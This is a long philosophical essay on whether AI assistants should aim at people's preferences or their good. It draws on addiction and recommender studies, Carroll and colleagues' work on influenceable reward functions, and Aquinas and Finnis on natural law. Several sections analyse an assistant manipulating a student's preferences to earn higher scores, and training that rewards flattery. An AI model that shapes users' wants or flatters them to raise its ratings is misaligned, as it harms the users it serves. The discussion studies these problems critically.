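The smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has no false belief to correct. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much social media use is like this. They ran an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020, which Brookings' *Digital addiction* summarises. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that the use is habit-forming. Letting people limit their own future screen time also cut it substantially, and someone with perfect self-control would have little reason to set a limit. Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Participants also reported losing less sleep, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*.

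The estimate is based on the assumption that the limits people set are a better guide to their interests than their scrolling. But setting a limit is also a choice, so these people revealed two conflicting preferences, and the theory of revealed preference has no rule for deciding which to serve. By the same estimate, about two thirds of social media use does not result from poor self-control.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter users engaged with to what they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two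 sets and asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected were angrier and more hostile to users' political opponents, and they made users feel worse about those opponents. In its own tests, Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm on. So users' behaviour did diverge from their stated wishes, but mainly over politics, and by less than critics of such algorithms might expect.

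Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets by what the user had asked for. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The ranking chose from only about 20 tweets per user, so the result may be weak evidence about a full-scale system. Still, if it is good for people to understand their political opponents, showing them what they ask for may not help them do so.

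### Preferences that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain *adaptive preferences*, which form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

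The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on satisfied desires understates how badly off they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were generally more deprived. The survey asked about health rather than preferences, but someone who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

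The man with the petrol would agree that something had gone wrong once he found out what was in the glass. A person with adaptive preferences may never agree, which makes these cases the strongest evidence for objective goods. They also create a problem for any system that maximises satisfaction, because it does the least for people with low expectations, who are the easiest to satisfy. For example, a student from a school that sends nobody to university might ask an assistant only for help scraping a pass, and the assistant could earn excellent ratings by giving her just that.

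Adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances is often sensible. Someone who loses her sight and comes to prefer a life built around music hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and it would be insulting to treat her new preferences as a symptom of her loss. Elster's account of adaptive preferences depends on how a preference formed, which a record of choices doesn't show. Nussbaum relies instead on a list of things every person should be able to do and be. This avoids guessing how anyone's preferences formed, but the list needs a justification.

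### Choosing against one's own interest

People also choose things that they know are worse for them. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others. If another person's suffering makes you feel worse, and you help partly for that reason, you act from *sympathy*, and helping can make you better off too. If ignoring the suffering would leave you no worse off, but you help because you think it is right, you act from *commitment*. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than another you could have chosen, so commitment, unlike sympathy, breaks the link between choice and welfare.

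Suppose the student turns down a finished essay because she thinks handing it in would be cheating, although she expects she would be happier if she took it. An economist would record a preference for coaching, but by her own estimate it would be wrong to infer that coaching benefits her more. Sen objected that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's choices, her interests and her view of what ought to be done, when these can all differ.

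Here, though, an assistant that served her welfare instead of her choice would do worse, because it would press the essay on her. So an assistant doesn't always have reason to override a preference that conflicts with a person's welfare. A desire theorist can say that only a person's desires about her own life count towards her welfare. But an observer would then have to sort her choices by motive, and a click on "coaching" looks the same whether she made it from conscience or curiosity.

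### When the assistant changes the preferences that score it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should maximise if its actions can change people's preferences. They replace the single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. The AI can safely take a course of action that is best according to every θ the person could reach, but if there isn't one, someone has to decide which θ to use to judge the AI's actions.

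Take the student in the first week of term, before she had any habits. Each night for two nights, the assistant can coach her, write her essay or leave her to it. She starts out eager to write. If the assistant writes an essay for her, she loses heart, and from then on she just wants the work done. The other two actions leave her as she is. Suppose she scores each night as follows:

| | Coaching | Finished essay | No help |
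|---|---|---|---|
| While eager | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Once resigned | −3 | +5 | 0 |

One natural rule is to add up the scores she gives each night. Coaching her twice scores 1 + 1 = 2. Writing both essays scores −2 + 5 = 3, because she is still eager on the first night but resigned on the second. So the assistant writes both essays, accepting a bad score on the first night because writing that essay makes her easier to please on the second.

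The incentive grows as the AI plans for more nights. Over ten nights, coaching earns 10 and essays earn −2 + 9 × 5 = 43. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple settings with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the change allows a higher average score in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring it about.

One remedy in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, was to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a system for making people less likely to regret being flattered. Having the system plan only one step ahead doesn't prevent it from manipulating users either, because some manipulation increases reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes users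 trust the site less later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which scores count. The table applies them to the student. In the "discouraged" variant, she would become discouraged by the second night if left alone, but coaching would keep her eager.

| Rule | Whose scores count | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each night | Writes both essays | It makes her easier to please |
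| Final reward | Hers at the end, for both nights | Writes both essays | Her early objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, for both nights | Coaches twice | Had she started out resigned, it would write essays even after a teacher revived her interest |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have given without the assistant | Coaches twice | If discouraged, she gets coaching and then an essay that she no longer wants |
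| Constrained real-time | Hers on each night, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Coaches twice | If discouraged, she gets no help until she has lost heart, and then an essay |
| Myopic reward | Hers tonight only | Coaches twice | If she is tired and wants an essay tonight, it writes one and ignores the effect on her |
| Privileged reward | Those of a state the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer decides which student is right |
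| ParetoUD | Everyone she could become must do at least as well as with no help | Nothing | She gets no help |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is to look for improvements that every possible version of the person would accept, but here there are none. Two nights of coaching score −6 by the resigned student's standards, and two essays score −4 by the eager student's. One of each scores −1 by the eager student's standards. Mixing them at random also fails, because the eager student needs at least two coaching sessions per essay to break even, while the resigned student will accept at most five for every three essays.

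Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise engagement over time to the real-time rule. They liken standard RLHF to the final-reward rule, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Their result is a set of counterexamples, not a proof that no rule could work. Each rule fails in some cases but might do well enough for most students, and people often help one another without having solved this problem. The real-time rule also adds scores from two different states of mind as though they shared a scale. If the resigned student's +5 were +1, coaching would score higher, 2 to −1, and it is hard to see what could establish which number is right. These reward functions also score the assistant's actions but can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. The eager student may dread becoming someone who only wants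 the work done, and the model doesn't explicitly account for that.

### What defenders of preferences can say

One defence is that preferences are the right target but ratings and clicks measure them crudely, so developers should ask people again a month later or look for regret. This deals well with the man and his petrol, and with much of what Allcott and colleagues found. It doesn't help with Carroll and colleagues' problem, because they assume that the AI already knows what the person would prefer in every state of mind. More data also won't reveal a settled preference if there isn't one. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering the question. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, and they can rank options differently depending on whether they choose, rate or price them.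 A preferentist can appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions, but that gives up the simplicity of going by their choices.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers another defence in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He thinks people's preferences are often good evidence of what makes them better off, though he denies that satisfying a preference is what makes them better off. The evidence is good when a person is choosing with her own benefit in mind, knows the relevant facts and judges well. This seems the most sensible account of why we usually let people choose their own meals. It also explains the failures above, since in each case one of these conditions doesn't hold.

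Hausman's view still justifies using preferences in training, but it is incompatible with preferentism because preferences are only a proxy for what is good for people. Developers need at least some rough ideas about what is good for people to know when the proxy is unreliable. Training can also make the proxy less reliable. A high rating is evidence of a useful reply only as long as useful replies are the main way to get one. Once a model can get the same rating by flattery, training will favour flattery too, and the rating becomes worse evidence the harder developers optimise for it.

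The economist Robert Sugden avoids the question of welfare. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their preferences are stable or consistent. He thinks economists should look for arrangements that each person can accept as being to her own advantage, and let her decide what to do with them. On this view, the student's inconsistency in picking the essay eight times and coaching twice is not a defect. Her choice to avoid cheating needs no special treatment, and nobody has to decide which of her selves is the real one.

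This is a good reason for an assistant to keep both options open and not to trick her out of either. Opportunity is less useful as a training target. A shop can put everything on the shelves, but an assistant has to choose one reply from countless possible ones, and the value of opportunity doesn't determine which. It also offers little guidance about a student who gets discouraged in the first week. Coaching is still available to her every night, so by Sugden's standard she has lost no opportunity, even though she no longer wants to learn to write.

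## Aquinas on human goods and their order

To show that the discouraged student has lost something, we need an account of her good that doesn't depend on what she wants now. Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) gave the classic natural law account in the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook he never finished. He divided it into questions, and each question into articles. In each article he lists objections to his own view, argues for it, and answers the objections. His best-known discussion of human goods is the second article of Question 94, in the first half of the second part (I-II, q. 94, a. 2). Its stated topic is whether natural law contains one precept or many.

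### Good as completion

Aquinas accepts Aristotle's remark that the good is what everything desires. He thinks we desire things because they are good, not the other way round, so he does not hold a desire theory of well-being, though the remark sounds like one. His reason, given in an earlier article, *Whether goodness differs really from being?* (CCEL), is that a thing is desirable only so far as it is perfect, and everything desires its own perfection. "Perfect" here means complete, as when an acorn has become a full-grown oak.

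What completes a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) explains that what is good for an oak depends on the nature of oaks, and what is good for a dog on the nature of dogs. A thing can exist without being as complete as it ought to be. A lame dog, for example, is as real as any other, but Aquinas would call it good only in a qualified sense.

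On this view, knowledge is good for the student because she is the kind of being that can understand things, and understanding completes that ability. It remains good for her when she gets discouraged. Adaptive preferences pose no problem for this view either, because malnourished women who feel no anger about their situation still lack health.

### From one principle to many goods

In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas compares reasoning about what to do with reasoning about what is true. Nobody can prove that the same statement can't be affirmed and denied at once, because any proof would already rely on that principle. Reasoning about what to do also needs a starting point that can't be proved. Everyone who acts is pursuing something they see as good in some way, so the first precept is to do and pursue good and to avoid evil.

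This precept gives very little guidance by itself, since even a thief sees something good in the money. The encyclopedia suggests reading it as a condition that an action must meet to make sense at all. If someone spends the night moving pebbles from one pile to another and can't name anything good about it (not even that it relaxes her), we can't understand what she is doing, though we don't think she is wicked.

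The content comes from natural inclinations. Aquinas holds that reason naturally grasps as good whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards, and he finds inclinations at three levels:

- **With everything that exists**, humans share a tendency to keep themselves in being. The good here is life, and the precepts concern preserving it.
- **With other animals**, they share an inclination to mate and to bring up their young.
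- **As rational beings**, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. The precepts include avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one has to live with.

An inclination in this sense is a tendency that something has because of the kind of thing it is. A plant's growth towards the light would count, but the student's wish at 11 p.m. to be done with her essay would not count just because she feels it. Bodily desires belong to natural law only so far as reason governs them. Aquinas doesn't present the list as complete, and he adds that people have discovered, by reasoning, many good ways of living to which nature doesn't directly incline them.

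### What serves what

Aquinas says that the order of the precepts follows the order of the inclinations. In Question 94 this order has three levels, running from inclinations humans share with everything else to those only rational beings have. He doesn't say there that knowledge outranks life, or that life takes priority when the two conflict, so an engineer who used the levels as a priority list would be adding a ranking that Aquinas doesn't give there.

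The ranking comes from Aquinas's discussion of happiness, in Questions 1 to 5, and it depends on some goods existing for the sake of others. *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In* considers the candidates for the highest good ("beatitude" is complete happiness) and rejects them in turn. People want money to buy things like food and housing, which they want for the sake of the body, and the body serves the soul. Aquinas argues that even staying alive can't be the highest aim, just as a captain's highest aim isn't to preserve the ship, since a ship is for sailing.

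Honour fails for a different reason. It is a sign of some excellence that a person already has, so it can't be what her excellence consists in. Similarly, the mark on a student's essay is supposed to be a sign of what she understands. If an AI assistant writes the essay, she gets the mark without the understanding. Pleasure, for Aquinas, follows from having a good, or from having something that merely seems good. The latter case fairly describes people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery.

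All of these ends serve a last end. *Man's Ultimate End* argues that if people wanted everything only for the sake of something further, they would never start wanting anything. The student may want the essay for the mark and the mark for the degree, but eventually she must want something for itself. This shows only that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, and different chains could stop in different places, so Aquinas argues separately that a person can have only one last end. A last end has to be a complete good that leaves nothing more to desire, and two separate things can't both be that.

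An objector offers pleasure, tranquillity, natural blessings and virtue as four last ends. Aquinas answers that the people who proposed them meant all four together, as one complete good. A non-religious reader could conclude that the last end is a whole life that includes health, friends and learning. But Aquinas thinks the human will wants good without limit, and that only God could satisfy it.

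Aquinas treats other goods, such as play and study for its own sake, as parts of a person's complete good and not merely as means to it. A person can act for the last end without always thinking about it, just as a traveller doesn't have to think of the destination at every step. *The Attainment of Beatitude* also allows for an incomplete happiness in this life. It consists mainly in acting virtuously, and people can reach it by their natural powers, though illness or misfortune can disrupt it. Perfect happiness comes only after death, with God's help.

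There are three claims about order here, and someone can accept one without the others. John Finnis, who builds on Aquinas, keeps a list of basic goods but denies that they are ranked by worth.

### Acting well without maximising

Aquinas, like utilitarians, explains right action in terms of goods, but he doesn't tell people to produce as much good as they can. According to the encyclopedia's account of his view, an act is right if it is in no way defective as a response to the good.

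An act can be defective because it subordinates a greater good to a lesser one. The encyclopedia's example is someone who seeks friendship with God in order to stay alive. A more ordinary case would be a student who wants to understand the French Revolution only as far as it will earn her marks. Wanting a good mark as well as understanding is fine, but she wants understanding only for the sake of the mark, so she has no reason left to learn once an assistant can get her the mark without any understanding.

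Intention can also spoil an act, and so can circumstances, as when someone professes her faith at the wrong moment. Aquinas thinks that murder and lying are directed against a good, and that no consequence can justify them. If a tutor tried to frighten the student into studying by lying about her ability, he would act wrongly even if she learned a great deal.

Aquinas's account of the last end also fits poorly with maximising. He holds that happiness is complete when nothing is missing, and he quotes Augustine's view that someone who has God is no happier for having other things too. He treats limitless desire for worldly things as a warning sign. People can have enough food and shelter, he thinks, but the desire for money has no natural limit. A reward model's score is like money in this way, because there is always a higher score to aim for.

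Aquinas lets people consider which of two goods is greater when they deliberate, but he rules out doing something defective to get the greater one. A consequentialist will ask why someone who cares about life shouldn't kill one innocent person to save five. Aquinas can answer that whoever intends the death sets himself against the good he says he is serving. That answer seems right if ethics is about how a person's will relates to what is good, but much less so if it is about how many people survive.

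### What prudence adds to rules

Aquinas didn't think anyone could write enough rules to settle every case. In *The Natural Law* he considers the rule that you should return what someone has left in your keeping. This usually holds, but not if the owner wants the property back to attack your country. Adding details about how to return it and what precautions to take doesn't help much, because they give the rule more ways to go wrong. The general principles of practical reason are the same for everyone, but we find more exceptions as we go further into particulars.

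People therefore need prudence, which for Aquinas means reasoning well about what to do, not caution. New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself* explains that a prudent person has to know both the general principles and the particular situation, since she must apply one to the other. She needs prudence where there is no fixed way to reach the goal, which is partly true of medicine and navigation but not of constructing a syllogism. There are infinitely many possible situations, but experience reduces them to a manageable number of typical ones.

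Suppose we give the student's assistant the rule "coach her, don't write for her". The rule fails on the night she has been in hospital with her brother and has a form to submit by midnight. We could add an exception for emergencies, but then someone has to define an emergency, and students will soon learn to invent them so that the assistant writes for them.

Prudence finds the means to ends that natural reason already supplies. Aquinas thinks that nobody can have it without wanting the right things, because prudence includes acting on what one has worked out. Someone who could predict perfectly what a wise tutor would do, but who didn't care whether the student learned anything, would not be prudent. This makes it difficult to test for prudence by looking at answers alone.

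### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Aquinas seems to make the same move. If people are naturally inclined to seek knowledge, why does it follow that they ought to? People also seem to be inclined towards power and prestige, which, the encyclopedia notes, natural law theorists leave off their lists of goods. If only some inclinations reveal goods, we need something besides the inclination to identify which ones.

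The American philosopher Germain Grisez answered that Aquinas never makes this inference. His 1965 commentary on the article, *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, began the theory now called "new natural law". He argues that Aquinas recognises many self-evident practical principles and doesn't deduce them all from the first one. On this theory, we don't deduce them from facts about human nature either. A child who keeps asking "why?" is already pursuing knowledge, and if she thinks about what she is doing, she can see that knowledge is worth having. Her curiosity prompts the insight but isn't a premise in an argument for it.

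This avoids Hume's objection but raises another problem. If one person finds it self-evident that knowledge is good in itself, and another finds it self-evident that prestige is, Grisez needs a way to choose between the two claims without appealing to self-evidence again.

More traditional Thomists (followers of Aquinas) think there was never a gap to avoid. In their view, a young plant needs water to flourish, so it ought to have water, and this "ought" is a fact about the plant. They also point out that for Aquinas, a statement can be self-evident and still depend on what you have learned. He says that once you understand that angels have no bodies, it is obvious that they don't take up space. Similarly, you may need some grasp of what human beings are before it is obvious that knowledge is good for them.

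But a weed needs water too, and that need gives the gardener no reason to water it. According to the encyclopedia, Hume's point doesn't refute the derivation but shows that it needs "bridge truths" connecting human nature with human goods.

The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot tried to supply something like this without God. Thompson noticed that when we describe how a kind of living thing lives, we aren't giving a statistic. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true although most mayflies die before they can breed, and it implies that something has gone wrong for a mayfly that dies before breeding. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot extended this idea to character. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, much as a lame wolf is. Human beings can't live well without trusting one another, so somebody who breaks promises whenever it suits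 him is defective as a human being.

John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It can agree that wolves hunt in packs and still ask why *it* should do so. Foot answers that reasoning about what to do is one of the things humans do well or badly, so there is no neutral standard of reason outside human life from which to ask the question. Her account shows that we can judge living things as good or defective without appealing to anyone's preferences, but it is less convincing as an answer to someone who admits he is defective by this standard and doesn't mind.

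### The same step in learning from behaviour

Preferentists can't use Hume against natural law unless they can justify their own step from what people prefer to what ought to be done. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that much work on value alignment infers an "ought" from an "is", as Hume complained others did. The fact that few people tell the truth doesn't entail that lying is ethical. Likewise, the fact that the student picked the finished essay 8 times in 10 doesn't entail that an assistant ought to write it.

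Kim and colleagues call alignment *mimetic* if the system imitates what people do, prefer or say, and *anchored* if designers tie its behaviour to values such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while one anchored to honesty would be honest except in familiar cases, such as lying to a gunman about where your spouse is.

Kim and colleagues' example of mimetic alignment is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Imitation worked better for a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This succeeded because the pedestrians were considerate, so the designers had already made part of the ethical decision when they chose whom the wheelchair would imitate. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might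 have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street.

Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues think the premise is false. People cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to adopt all the values they observe in one another, so they would hardly want machines to. A more technical premise has the same problem. One project collected millions of answers about whom a self-driving car should save and combined them by Borda count, the same voting rule that reward models implicitly apply to pooled comparisons. The result tells us what the car should do only if we assume that the option with the most points is the right one.

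These objections work better against imitation than against preference satisfaction. Stuart Russell's proposed machine would try to give people what they want, which presumably includes not being cheated, so it wouldn't cheat just because people do. But Russell still needs the premise that machines ought to satisfy preferences, and data about preferences can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents similarly shows that an observer needs normative assumptions even to work out what a person's preferences are.

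So Hume's objection favours neither side. Preferentists have to argue that people's preferences should guide a machine, and natural law theorists have to argue that human nature should. Anyone who anchors a system to honesty also has to explain why honesty should guide it.

### Different people, and people without God

Aquinas considers the objection that people are too different to share one natural law, since some are inclined towards pleasure and others towards honours. He replies that it is right for everyone to direct their inclinations by reason, whatever those inclinations are. He also allows that the same act can be virtuous for one person and vicious for another because their circumstances differ. On this view, natural law doesn't require every student to want the same career or learn in the same way.

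Aquinas is less accommodating about disagreement over the goods themselves. He says that everyone wants a complete good, but some look for it in riches and others in pleasure. He thinks we should rely on the judgment of people with well-ordered desires, as we would ask someone with good taste which sweet thing is the most pleasant. He also thinks that passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition can corrupt a person's moral knowledge, and he cites Julius Caesar's report that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with banditry.

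Sometimes this is the correct explanation. But it is dangerous, because anyone can use it to dismiss people who disagree with them, by treating the disagreement itself as proof of bad taste. If an AI developer collected judgments only from wise people, somebody would have to pick them, and the choice would depend on the values in dispute.

A separate difficulty is that Aquinas's theory is religious. He regards natural law as the way rational creatures take part in God's plan for the universe, and the encyclopedia concludes that his full theory is incompatible even with agnosticism. Foot and Thompson show that one can drop the lawgiver and still ground goods in human nature, but it is less clear what then happens to the order of goods. Without God as the last end, money still serves health, and a person still can't learn anything if she is dead. But the reason for thinking that everything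 serves one supreme good is gone, and anyone who wants to rank friendship against knowledge will need a new basis for doing so. A developer whose users follow many religions or none could probably use Aquinas's goods and his point about means and ends, but not his claim that God is the last end.

### Human nature as a standard for AI

Some Thomists now propose that AI should be aligned to natural law. They argue that preferences get their authority from the people who have them, and rules get theirs from whoever wrote them. They think that idealising the preferences is only circular. Someone who seizes control can therefore substitute other preferences or rules, and there is no higher standard by which the replacement is wrong. They argue that human nature can't be replaced in this way. A triangle has three sides whatever anybody decrees, and a heart that doesn't pump blood is failing no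 matter who is in charge. If human flourishing is a matter of fact in the same way, nobody can redefine it, however powerful they are.

This is true of the standard but not of the system. A dictator can't change what is good for people, but he can train an AI on a false account of it, just as he could build a calculator that gives wrong sums. With an objective standard, his victims can say that he is mistaken, and not merely that they would have preferred something else. That has some value, but natural law isn't the only way to get it. Someone could hold that satisfying people's preferences is objectively good for them, and the dictator couldn't change that either. The argument shows at most that alignment needs an objective standard, not that the standard has to be human nature.

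The same Thomists think that Gabriel gave up on objective interests too quickly. He objected that stealing can be in a person's interest and still be wrong. They reply that a thief damages his own good by stealing, so the conflict is only apparent. If they are right, interests would be a much better alignment target, but their reply requires showing that injustice always harms the person who commits it, which philosophers have argued about since Plato.

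Critics have doubted that anyone could find an objective standard, because human knowledge always comes from some point of view. Thomists reply that objectivity doesn't require infallibility. We can be wrong about physics because there are facts about it, and the same may be true of flourishing. Medicine, psychology and history tell us a lot about what harms people. They help much less when goods conflict, because no experiment will show how much time with friends is worth giving up to write a better essay.

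Critics have also objected that the parts and activities of living things rarely have just one function. Leg muscles help the heart circulate blood, and bones make blood cells as well as holding the body up. People eat together for company, and sex creates bonds between them besides producing children. Human minds also vary, and a society in which everyone thought the same way would be poorer. Thomists can accept all of this, since a heart with several functions can still fail at one of them, and they regard variation as one expression of human nature.

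Prohibitions are harder to derive from nature when an activity has several functions. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas calls sex between men contrary to nature because it conflicts with the union of male and female that is natural to all animals. This argument is much weaker if sex also serves companionship and if, as biologists have found, many animals have sex with partners of their own sex. It also illustrates how people can read the opinions of their own time into human nature and sincerely believe they found them there.

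Partly for such reasons, some Thomists don't want developers to train a system to score well on a list of goods. They would rather have the system understand what is good for people, as a person can understand the purpose of a rule rather than just follow it. Such a system might handle the student's night at the hospital better than any rule would. But its developers would need to check whether it had understood correctly, and for that they would need some description of the human good.

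## Finnis on basic goods without a ranking

John Finnis, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and Notre Dame, gives such a description in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), building on Grisez's reading of Aquinas. A *basic good*, in his sense, is something worth having or doing for its own sake, so pursuing it makes sense without any further reason. Finnis names seven, denies that any ranks above the others, and leaves people to decide how much of their lives to give to each.

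### Seven goods, and later marriage

- **Life:** being in good shape to run one's own life, which includes health and freedom from the pain that comes with injury.
- **Knowledge:** understanding things for the sake of understanding them.
- **Play:** doing things that have no point beyond doing them, alone or with others.
- **Aesthetic experience:** enjoying beauty, whether one makes it or finds it.
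- **Sociability:** living at peace with other people and, at its best, friendship, in which one acts for a friend's sake.
- **Practical reasonableness:** using one's own intelligence to choose what to do and what sort of person to be.
- **Religion:** working out how human life relates to whatever lies behind the universe, and living accordingly. Finnis thinks this question matters even if the right answer is that there is no God.

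Finnis leaves courage and generosity off his list of basic goods because he regards them as ways of pursuing those goods. He leaves out wealth because it is only a means to them. He also leaves out pleasure, using Nozick's experience machine to argue that we want to make discoveries and have friends, not just to have the experience of doing so.

He also thinks nobody ever finishes pursuing a basic good. After the student finishes an essay on the French Revolution, there is still more for her to know. Finnis therefore says that people *participate* in a good by doing things like reading a book or meeting a friend.

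In 1980 Finnis described marriage as a commitment people make for the sake of friendship and children. He and his colleagues later counted it as a basic good in its own right, and Tollefsen includes it in his list of the school's basic goods in *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*.

### The sceptic about knowledge

Finnis thinks it is self-evident that knowledge is worth having, and that anyone who has asked questions and found answers can see this. He doesn't mean that babies know it, that everyone agrees, or that it comes with a feeling of certainty. Like Grisez, he doesn't infer it from people's curiosity. He compares it to the principles behind scientific reasoning, such as the preference for simple theories that predict well. Nobody can prove all of these principles without relying on some of them, but someone who rejected them couldn't do science.

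He adds an argument against anyone who seriously says that knowledge is not a good:

1. She thinks her claim is worth making.
2. She thinks so because the claim is true.
3. She therefore believes that truth is worth pursuing and knowing.
4. That belief contradicts her claim.

The sentence "I do not exist" fails in a similar way. It isn't a contradiction, but nobody can say it truly.

Finnis claims only that nobody can coherently argue that knowledge isn't good, not that he has proved it is. His argument can't refute a sceptic who stays silent, and it can't refute the student either, because she asserts nothing when she picks the finished essay.

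The argument may show even less than he thinks. The sceptic might speak up because she believes that people who pursue knowledge for its own sake waste their lives. She would then value this truth as a means, which is consistent with denying that knowledge is good in itself. She could also think that a few truths are worth knowing but that most, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn, are not. Even if everyone who argues has to assume that truth is good, that assumption could still be false.

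The argument also does not extend to the other six goods, since someone can say "friendship is worthless" without contradicting herself. For these, Finnis asks readers to reflect on their own lives and see whether they agree. He also mentions anthropologists' findings that every society values human life, has friendship and play, and treats its dead with some ritual. He offers these findings as reminders of what people can find worthwhile, not as premises, so he has the same difficulty as Grisez with someone who reflects and still disagrees.

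### No ranking and no common scale

Finnis calls the goods equally basic, meaning that each is self-evidently good, none is just a part of another or a means to it, and each can reasonably seem the most important when we concentrate on it. To someone drowning, staying alive matters most and play seems optional. A scholar may see life mainly as what makes study possible. We can also see work as a way to make time for play, which would make play the point of everything. Finnis concludes that the goods have no objective ranking.

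This doesn't quite follow. A coin held close to the eye looks bigger than the moon, but there is still a fact about which is bigger. Finnis needs some reason to think there is no such fact about how the goods rank.

Finnis also claims that the basic goods are *incommensurable*, meaning they share no common scale on which we could trade amounts of one against amounts of another. He compares adding up goods to adding up the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. We could count a square inch as equal to an ounce, but we would be adopting a system of measurement rather than discovering that the two are equal.

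If Finnis is right, the utilitarian instruction to produce the greatest net good makes no sense. It would make sense if all human beings had one purpose, or if everything they pursued had something in common, such as satisfying a desire. But he sees no reason to give a desire to keep people ignorant the same initial claim to satisfaction as a desire to learn. A reward model trained only on people's choices can't make that distinction.

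Finnis still allows many comparisons. It is better to stun someone than to maim him, if one of the two is unavoidable. A medicine that cures and relieves pain is better than one that only relieves pain, and life matters more than property.

Things without a common unit can still have an order, as when a teacher knows which of two essays is better but can't say by how much. Koons argues in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that Finnis and his colleagues deny even this order between goods. Finnis also denies it between some options within a single good. He thinks a beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have an appeal the other lacks, so neither is objectively better.

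Koons finds four ways in which the theory still lets people choose between such options. They can follow their feelings, keep to their earlier commitments, reject an option that breaks a moral norm, or protect the good that the other one depends on, as when someone gives up a concert to look after her health so that she can hear more music later. Koons agrees that some goods have no ranking but denies that this is true of all goods, and he would put harmony with God above the rest.

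People who aren't religious can share his doubt. It seems odd to say that nothing about a lifelong friendship makes it better than a good card game. Finnis could answer that giving up the friendship for the game is wrong because it breaks a commitment or treats friendship as worthless. That explains why the choice is wrong, but many people will still think the friendship was also worth more.

Since the goods have no order of their own, Finnis thinks each person has to give them one. A scholar puts knowledge ahead of the medicine or music she might have taken up, and may later abandon her career to nurse a sick husband. That would change her plan of life but not the relation between the goods. He thinks the reasons for choosing one order over another come from a person's temperament, upbringing, abilities and opportunities. The student can therefore give most of her evenings to an orchestra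 instead of history, but she would be unreasonable to think that knowledge is worthless.

### From goods to moral norms

The seven goods don't settle what is right, since thieves pursue them too. Finnis gets morality from practical reasonableness, which is one of the goods and also tells people how to pursue the others. He sets out nine requirements:

1. **A plan of life:** have a coherent set of commitments instead of drifting or following every impulse.
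2. **No arbitrary preferences among goods:** concentrate on some, but don't treat the rest as worthless.
3. **No arbitrary preferences among people:** you may look after yourself first, but judge yourself and others by the same standards.
4. **Detachment:** don't let one project become so important that your life would seem meaningless if it failed.
5. **Commitment:** don't drop your commitments lightly, and look for better ways to carry them out.
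6. **Efficiency, within reason:** use methods that work, and consider consequences as far as the other requirements allow.
7. **Respect for every basic good in every act:** never choose directly against one.
8. **The common good:** support the good of the communities you belong to.
9. **Conscience:** don't do what you judge to be wrong.

Moral norms come from applying these requirements to the goods. Suppose the student hides a library book so that her classmates can't use it. Their learning is as good for them as hers is for her, so she is arbitrarily preferring herself, which is unfair.

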